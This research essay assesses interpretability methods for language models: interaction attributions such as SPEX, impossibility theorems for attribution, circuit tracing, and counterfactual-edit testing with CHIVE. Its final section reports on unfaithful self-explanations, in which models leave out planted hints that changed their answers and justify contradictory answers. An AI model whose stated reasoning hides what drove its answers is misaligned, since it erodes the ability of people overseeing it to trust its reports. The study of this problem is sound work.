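Understanding a sentence also requires binding, which means connecting each thing to its own role or property. Masking is poorly suited to testing this because hiding words in "dog bites man" can produce eight versions, including the full sentence and an empty one, but never "man bites dog".

Suppose two models judge whether the man gets hurt in "dog bites man". The first gives a score of 1 if all three words are present, in any order. The second gives 1 only if they are present in that order. Both give 1 to the full sentence and 0 to the seven versions with words missing, so both have a third-order interaction of 1 and no other interactions. On "man bites dog", the first model still gives 1 and the second gives 0.

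Here, a model that ignores grammar has exactly the same interaction among subject, verb and object as we would expect from a model that understands grammar, so the interaction can't tell us which kind of model we have. Using a placeholder instead of deleting the word makes no difference, because masking can empty a role but can't give it to someone else. In "___ bites man", for example, the attacker is missing but the man is still the victim.

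The same limit applies to images. Blurring can hide a dog or a basketball, but it can't move the dog away from the ball or show it sleeping. This matters in practice because the CLIP-type models that Delisle and Perona tested seemed to detect colors but often failed to connect them to the right objects. Such a model could show a strong interaction between a red patch and a cup in a picture of a red cup, and still accept a caption that calls the cup blue.

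### When no interaction appears

A model can also combine parts by a general rule without producing an interaction. Suppose a model has to give the total number of chairs in 3 rows of 4, and it treats any number missing from the prompt as one.

| Numbers in the prompt | Model's answer | Natural logarithm of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 |
| 3 rows | 3 | 1.10 |
| 4 chairs per row | 4 | 1.39 |
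| both | 12 | 2.48 |
| **Interaction** | **6** | **0** |

The interaction disappears on the logarithmic scale because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the question instead asked for the total of 3 red chairs and 4 blue ones, and the model counted missing chairs as zero, the answers would be 0, 3, 4 and 7, with no interaction on the ordinary scale. In both cases the model uses a rule that works for new numbers.

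A missing interaction is informative only if the correct rule would have produced one on the scale used. The car wash experiment by Li and colleagues meets this condition because distance should matter only for the trip to the coffee shop, giving one sloping line and one flat line. No rescaling that preserves order can make those lines parallel, so the roughly parallel curves in the results count against the correct rule.

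### Interactions as "inference patterns"

In more than 20 papers, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed a much stronger claim for interactions, that AND and OR interactions are the basic patterns a network uses to reach its output. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) argues that if a small set of interactions reproduces the network's output on every masked version of an input, each interaction in the set can count as a symbolic concept that the network has learned.

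The group itself has been somewhat cautious. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* calls the claim counterintuitive and considers the earlier evidence for it insufficient. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) concludes that we can "roughly" regard interactions as a network's primitive inference patterns.

The case for interactions rests on four findings set out by Lou, Chen and colleagues: interactions reproduce the model's output on masked inputs, only a few of them are large, many recur across inputs and networks, and a given interaction usually favors the same answer wherever it occurs. Ren and colleagues chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and found that three language models averaged about 30 to 50 important interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs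 Using Interactions*, the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions were enough to match a model's outputs closely.

The first finding is weak evidence of compositional reasoning, because a full set of AND interactions can reproduce any function. If we assign random numbers to the eight masked versions of "dog bites man", eight coefficients will match them exactly, even though no inference produced the numbers. The more informative finding is that a few interactions often suffice. This shows that the model's responses can be described simply, but not how the model produces them.

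The list of interactions isn't unique, either. Lou, Chen and colleagues give the example "The girl is happy and excited", where either adjective conveys a positive mood. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of the two words is present and 0 otherwise. A single OR interaction of +1 reproduces the scores for all four combinations of present and absent words. Three AND interactions also reproduce them: +1 for "happy", +1 for "excited" and −1 for the pair. The Fourier transform needs four coefficients. Because all three descriptions fit the same responses, we can't tell from the responses whether the network used one pattern, three or four.

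Zhang's group prefers the shortest list, which is sensible for readers, but the shortest list isn't necessarily a list of the steps the network takes. Whether a network looks simple can also depend on the choice of description. Ren and colleagues point out that judging whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones does not produce sparse AND interactions, but the same judgment can be a single coefficient in the Fourier transform that SPEX uses.

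The claims also cover only the words the researchers chose as features. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) states that its interactions match the inference logic among the selected parts of an input, not all of the network's logic for that input.

Recent work tries to strengthen the case by comparing models. For Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, an interaction is shared if two models have it on the same prompt with the same sign. They compared 15 open models and measured how much of the score came from shared interactions:

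κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of unshared effects|)

The average κ was between 61 and 77 percent for pairs of the more advanced models and lower for older ones such as Falcon-7B. Shared interactions also tended to involve fewer words. Lou, Yan and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of inference patterns.

But κ can be high even when most interactions are unshared. The models had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 unshared ones, whose positive and negative effects largely canceled out. If the shared effects add up to +2 and the unshared ones consist of +10 and −9, κ is 2/(2 + 1) = 67 percent, although the unshared effects are more than nine times as large in total magnitude. Lou, Yan and colleagues regard the canceling effects as something like noise. They may be right, but large opposing effects could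 also come from a model that weighs evidence for and against an answer.

The choice of test cases probably also raised the agreement. For each pair of models, the study explained a token that ranked high in both, so it left out predictions on which they clearly disagreed. It tested no closed models, and Lou, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions for a single token may not capture reasoning over several steps.

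Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show whether an interaction reflects a rule or a memorized phrase, because models trained on much of the same text can memorize the same things. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes an interaction among "laws", "of" and "motion" that makes "acceleration" more likely. Any model trained on some physics text could have it. The paper calls an interaction "generalizable" if a second model shares it, but compositional reasoning requires that the same rule work for new combinations.

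The same paper does provide good evidence that interactions are useful. It tracked them while several open models were fine-tuned (trained further on a specialized dataset). Early in fine-tuning, the models mostly lost complex interactions that canceled each other out and that other models didn't share. Later they gained new ones of the same kind, and these gains correlated strongly with a widening gap between training and test losses, the usual sign of overfitting. A developer could treat such gains as a warning to stop training, whether or not each interaction is a step in the model's reasoning.

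The instability of interactions under trivial rewording is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. When a change to the prompt template altered the answer, only 2.7 to 6.8 percent of the important interactions kept both their sign and their approximate size. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* attributes this to the models, and argues that interactions reveal an unreliability that is not visible in the answers. Part of the instability could instead come from the arithmetic. A fourth-order AND interaction adds and subtracts 16 scores, so if each score shifts by 0.04, the interaction can change by as much as 0.64. The list of "inference patterns" would then look quite different even though the model's behavior had changed very little.

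### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems limit what feature attribution can reveal. The best known, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), applies to methods such as SHAP that give one score per feature and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

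If a model estimates the chance of getting a loan from income alone, completeness requires income's score to equal the applicant's chance minus the average chance. If both are 60 percent, the score is zero, whether a small raise would help the applicant, hurt them or make no difference. This is because the score depends on the model's estimates for people with very different incomes.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For a flexible class of models, any score is compatible with any behavior near the input, so no test that uses only the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. If a test detects some behavior at least 80 percent of the time in every model that has it, it will also wrongly report that behavior at least 80 percent of the time, or arbitrarily close to 80 percent, in some models that lack it.

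This is a worst case, but their experiments suggest that it matters in practice. On neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost every task. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

The theorem doesn't directly cover interactions between hidden and visible features. It assumes that features vary continuously, or at least take many values, but a masked feature has only two states. A complete list of interactions also loses no information about the masks, since it reproduces the score for each one.

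The idea behind the proof does carry over, however. A flexible enough class of models includes ones that respond identically to every mask of "dog bites man" but differ in any way we like on "man bites dog". These models all have the same interactions, so no test based on the interactions alone can be guaranteed to beat guessing about the reversed sentence. This generalizes the argument about the rule and the lookup, and it has the same gap, because training makes some of these models far more likely than others and a worst-case theorem does not account for that.

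*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which is that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated. Scores for groups of features can succeed in these cases, but they don't solve the problem of predicting responses to new inputs.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If income and debt ratio carry similar information, one training run may rely more on income and the next more on debt ratio, so a faithful ranking has to reverse their order. They found such instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Their theorem concerns average importance across retrained models and does not limit explanations of one answer from one fixed model. They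 also misdescribe a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both properties, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the consequences of having both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then testing that directly with queries. In one of their examples, the question is whether small changes to any of ten features affect the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

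### An assessment by one of SPEX's authors

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) rate interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. They are rather critical of SPEX, which Bin Yu had earlier co-authored. They judge it on its use with HotpotQA, where the aim is to show that a model really combines facts from different documents.

| Tier | What it requires | Rating | Main reasons |
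|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and an explanation that is faithful and useful | Partial | Better surrogate fit than marginal methods, but the combinations are hard to interpret |
| 2 | Review by experts or comparison with trusted knowledge | Partial | Comparison with human annotations, which do not describe combinations |
| 3 | Stable results that different users understand in the same way | Unaddressed | Ambiguous meaning of the interactions, and no interactive review |
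| 4 | Success across many datasets and settings | Partial | Works with any model, but tested on only a handful of datasets |
| 5 | New predictions that later experiments confirm | Unaddressed | No demonstrated way to act on the results or improve the model's reasoning |

The first rating seems generous. The tier requires an explanation to reflect the system's internal decision-making, and Sanchez and Yu accept SPEX's better surrogate fit as verification of this. But a surrogate could fit the rule model and the lookup model equally well, so surrogate fit can't show which kind of decision-making the system uses.

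Sanchez and Yu's criticism under the second tier is partly mistaken. They describe the annotations as a flat set of words, but Kang and colleagues compared sentences with sentences. Sanchez and Yu's underlying point still holds, because a list of marked sentences doesn't show how a reader should combine them.

SPEX has slightly more evidence on the fifth tier than its rating suggests. When Butler and colleagues replaced the four words that SPEX had identified in the trolley problem, GPT-4o mini's errors almost disappeared. This experiment tested a prediction from SPEX, though on a single prompt.

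For comparison, Sanchez and Yu rate iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions in biological data, as robust on three tiers and partial on two. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested. Yu also helped develop that method, and it inspired the five tiers, so its high rating is not independent. The low ratings for SPEX are more credible, since Yu had no obvious reason to rate it harshly.

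### Tracing a step inside the model

The rule and the lookup give the same answers to every mask but compute them differently. A researcher with access to the model's internals could therefore in principle tell them apart, but access alone is not enough. Sanchez and Yu discuss a method that finds important attention heads, the components that move information between words, in a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. They conclude that the circuit formed by these heads shows how the computation flows but not the medical reasons for a grade.

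Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to tracing a chain of reasoning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated parts of the model with a more interpretable network and traced how its units influenced one another. Between "Dallas" and "Austin", they found a group of units that represent Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

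They then tested whether the model used this step by replacing the activity of the Texas units with activity representing California, taken from a similar prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized that this sentence ends in "Austin", changing the state should have made no difference.

Masking could not have shown this, because hiding "Dallas" or "capital" would probably reveal the same interaction between the two words in a model that had memorized a direct link from them to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use both routes, which an attribution would merge into one number.

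Internal tracing has serious limits too. The interpretable network only approximates the model, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a closed model like this one.

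## Testing an attribution with meaningful changes to the input

Outsiders cannot trace the steps inside a closed model, but they can edit its input to test a prediction about how the output will change. These counterfactual edits either change the input's meaning or keep the meaning and change the wording. They can produce inputs that masking cannot, such as "man bites dog" or a new puzzle about Dora, Eve and Finn, because masks only remove parts of the original input. Interactions help researchers choose which of the many possible edits to try.

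### From an interaction to a prediction

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. A user asked it to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit.

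The two names may mislead the model jointly. If so, changing either name should remove most of the errors, even though the code still does the same thing.

| Names in the code | Responses with the error, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| max, min | 26 |
| a, min | 5 |
| max, offset | 2 |
| a, b | 1 |

The prediction holds. The interaction is (26 − 5 − 2 + 1)/30 = 0.67, though it would differ slightly if the last row used "offset" instead of "b". It is also positive in log-odds, so it is not an artifact of the probability scale. Every version is ordinary working code, so strange input can't explain these results.

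Control edits test other explanations. The error rate was still 93 percent after the rest of the script was removed, so the surrounding code did not cause the errors. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate from 87 to 43 percent. The investigation treats this as refuting the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful. That conclusion is too strong, because the drop is about four standard errors and so is unlikely to be chance.

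A researcher can test an interaction from SPEX in the same way. The researcher first writes down which edits should change the answer, and by how much, and which should not. The edits should separate the familiar wording from the underlying relation, and the controls should change about as much text without touching the suspected cause. The researcher then samples all the versions in mixed order, because a model's answers can shift over time. Himmelreich found that the same version of GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the same trolley question 30 percent of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14 percent of the time nine days later.

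### How many responses a comparison needs

With 30 responses to each of two prompts, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30)

Near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) = 0.13, so the 95 percent margin is about 25 percentage points. Renaming both of Gemma's parameters lowered the error rate by 83 points, far outside that margin. A fall from 60 to 45 percent would be within it and could easily be due to chance.

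For an interaction, the standard error is 0.18. With 100 responses per prompt, the standard error of a difference falls to 0.07. Trying many edits also makes false positives more likely. Among 15 edits that do nothing, one will quite often appear to move the rate by 25 points, so the most successful edit needs a second test with new responses.

### A proposed trolley test

The published synonym test by Butler and colleagues could be extended to stories where pulling the lever is right, but nobody appears to have done this. The extended test varies both the wording of the story and the direction of the danger, giving four stories. In the familiar wording, a trolley is heading either away from five people or toward them, and a lever can switch its direction. In the new wording, a loose barge is drifting either away from five swimmers or toward them, and a wheel can reverse its course. Nobody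 is in the way in the other direction, and all four stories keep the warning about strain. The model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" (or "turn the wheel") is true or false.

The right answers, from left to right in the table, are "True", "False", "True" and "False". The table gives the share of "True" answers that each way of answering would produce.

| How the model answers | Trolley, away | Trolley, toward | Barge, away | Barge, toward |
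|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies a general rule | high | low | high | low |
| Recalls the famous puzzle, but applies the rule to the barge | low | low | high | low |
| Recalls the famous puzzle, but follows the strain warning for the barge | low | low | high | high |
| Prefers the word "False" | low | low | low | low |

If the model applies a general rule, direction would matter equally in the barge and trolley wordings. Direction would matter only in the barge wording if the model relies on a memorized pattern, or in neither if it just follows the warning.

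The test also needs a control for GPT-4o mini's bias toward particular answer words. Himmelreich asked the July 2024 version whether to pull the lever in the ordinary trolley problem, and it answered "Yes" all 100 times. When he changed the labels so that "Yes" meant not pulling, it still answered "Yes" 91 times. In the proposed test, removing "not" from the statement would reverse every correct answer and so reveal such a bias. A second control would replace four other words in the trolley story.

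Asking the model separately which way the trolley is heading would show whether it can read the changed detail, but it could read the detail and still not use it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and returned to the usual growth pattern.

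A single barge story could be unrepresentative, so the test needs perhaps 20 versions of each story. With 30 responses to each of the four combinations, that makes 2,400 queries, or about $38 at the earlier estimate of 1.6 cents each. That is less than the $49 for a single ProxySPEX run on a 64-word prompt with one response per mask.

### A proposed image test

Kang and colleagues concluded from interactions between image cells that LLaVA understood the dog was playing with the basketball. If so, the model should stop saying "playing" when the dog and the ball are still in the image but the dog is doing something else. The test below, also only a proposal, keeps the original question, "What is shown in this image?", and counts how often the reply says the dog is playing with the basketball.

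| Image | Model that recognizes the relation | Model that associates dogs and balls with playing | Model that relies on the dog's pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog pawing at a basketball | often | often | often |
| Dog asleep beside a basketball | rarely | often | rarely |
| Dog leaping for a frisbee, with a basketball beside it | rarely | often | often |

The third image is the most informative because it contains a dog, a basketball and a playful pose but not the relation. An image editor should change only the dog and the frisbee. Mirroring the picture or changing the color of the grass would serve as controls, since neither should affect the answer.

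Even a model that passes all three might have learned the difference from many photos of dogs with balls. Repeating the test with a goat and a pumpkin would help to rule this out. Success with the dog alone would favor a pattern learned for familiar pairs over a general rule for "playing with".

Vision-language models have failed a similar test. Fascendini and colleagues describe work by Tomer Ullman, who showed models lines of different lengths arranged like a famous illusion in which equal lines look unequal. The models' answers described an illusion, although the lines really were unequal.

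### Thousands of investigations with CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellows program, found the randomNum error with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system they published in August 2026. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt. The prompts come mostly from real conversations. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the evaluations, flags unexpected behavior and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. Each experiment edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs. A judge then rates how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs $1 to $2, excluding the cost of generating responses from the model under study.

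Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not the resulting explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. The "true" label is very reliable, since 50 points is almost four standard errors even when the rate is near 50 percent. The "false" label is less reliable, because an edit with a real effect of 25 points would have a measured effect within the 15-point limit about one time in five.

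They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict these effects. They gave a predictor model the conversation and a proposed edit, and it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few labeled components.

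The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
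| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and after many changes to the settings. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases where the edit changed the behavior.

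Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this finding. Anyone who can query the model could run the edit directly, so the test is a stand-in for harder questions that have no clean edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. All three tools only read activations. The study excluded methods that change them, such as swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because these come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable. Most of the behaviors were also fairly simple, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable but treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

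The result is mildly encouraging for people studying closed models, because a predictor given only the conversation did as well as one also given activations. The study did not test interaction attributions, but its method would suit them well. If a predictor given both the conversation and SPEX's interactions scored clearly above 0.81, that would be better evidence for SPEX than a high surrogate fit on random masks.

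### New combinations and multi-step questions

Another way to test for a general rule is to check whether a model can handle each part of a problem and also combine the parts in a new way. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 967 four-step questions. One question is which political party, in the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida*, was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose 3 people from 7. A model has to identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his country as Ireland, calculate 35, and find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. The models also answered each step as a separate question.

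| Model | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. When a model had answered all four steps correctly, it got the full question right only about 60 percent of the time without written reasoning, averaged across models. Written reasoning raised that score by 21.9 points, but it did not help when three of the steps were wrong. Models therefore often fail to combine facts they have, although lucky guesses on the separate steps account for some of the gap.

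Gu and colleagues also found that models did worst on the fourth step, which they attribute to the difficulty of combining several facts. This explanation is less convincing, because the models received the correct answers to the earlier steps and the fourth question may just be harder.

A model may also be able to combine some facts but not others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers on invented facts and on some two-step combinations of them. The models learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared in other combinations during training. If they had learned the second fact only by itself, they stayed near chance, even though they knew both facts. Running the data through the same layers twice largely solved the problem. A behavioral test should therefore vary both facts, because a model that can combine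 one set of facts may fail with another.

Simple two-step questions can be hard for language models even when the prompt supplies all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested research models on prompts with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters, were right about half the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

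These research models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. GPT-6 Astra can answer some four- or five-step questions without reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually fails beyond two or three steps. Results from models even a few months old may therefore understate what current models can do.

Memorized answers are a problem for these tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" only because it links her to that country. Outsiders cannot check a closed model's training data, so invented facts are safer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained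 models including GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Composition also matters in practical tasks. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) combined familiar parts of web pages into new tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 97 percent of tasks with three parts but only 46 percent with eight. Small errors accumulate over many steps even if a model uses the right method, as Malek and colleagues point out, but if each part had the same independent chance of failure, 97 percent with three parts would imply about 92 percent with eight. The much larger fall suggests that combining the parts added difficulty, though the pages were presumably also more crowded. With the paper's method, GPT-4o mini completed 88 percent of the eight-part tasks, so the difficulty was not a fixed limit of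 the model.

### The model's own account

A researcher could also ask the model why it gave an answer, or read its reasoning where the provider shows it. These accounts are easy to get and sometimes right, but recent studies give good reasons not to rely on them. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues, first released in 2025, in which leading models could answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to justify each answer.

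In an example from CHIVE, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous.

Karvonen and colleagues also planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer B, and asked models to explain their answers. When the hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B mentioned it 9 percent of the time on exam questions and 1 percent of the time on moral judgments. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 38 percent and 0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 was also unreliable as an outside reader of the same conversations. On the moral judgments, it always attributed the answer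 to the hint, whether or not the hint had made a difference.

The models' ordinary explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their own explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in which self-explanations helped. That study covered classifications of structured data, where the possible reasons are probably easier to list than in open-ended conversations.

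Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the measured effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. Earlier studies disagree about whether models have such an advantage, so a self-report deserves no special trust without further evidence.

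Another test is whether the stated steps are enough to reach the answer. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) had GPT-4o mini write out its steps for a problem, then gave the same model only those steps, without the original problem or any intermediate results. On problems it had solved the first time, the model recovered 98.1 percent of the answers in grade-school math but only 38.5 percent in HotpotQA, where the steps lacked the necessary facts. A high score shows that the steps form a workable method, but the model may have reached its first answer another way.

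Counterfactual edits can test whether a model's stated reason affected its answer. If GPT-4o mini said that it would pull the lever to save the five people, a researcher could replace the people with five empty crates. If the model had given its real reason, its answer should change. If it still favored pulling the lever, the stated reason would be wrong or at least incomplete.

This check only covers reasons that the model mentions. In another CHIVE example, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and Qwen3-8B described Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, its reasoning did not discuss how to portray Wilson at all. When the investigator replaced his name with a fictional one, the description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. An attribution that hid the name could have detected its effect, even though the model's reasoning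 did not indicate that the name mattered.
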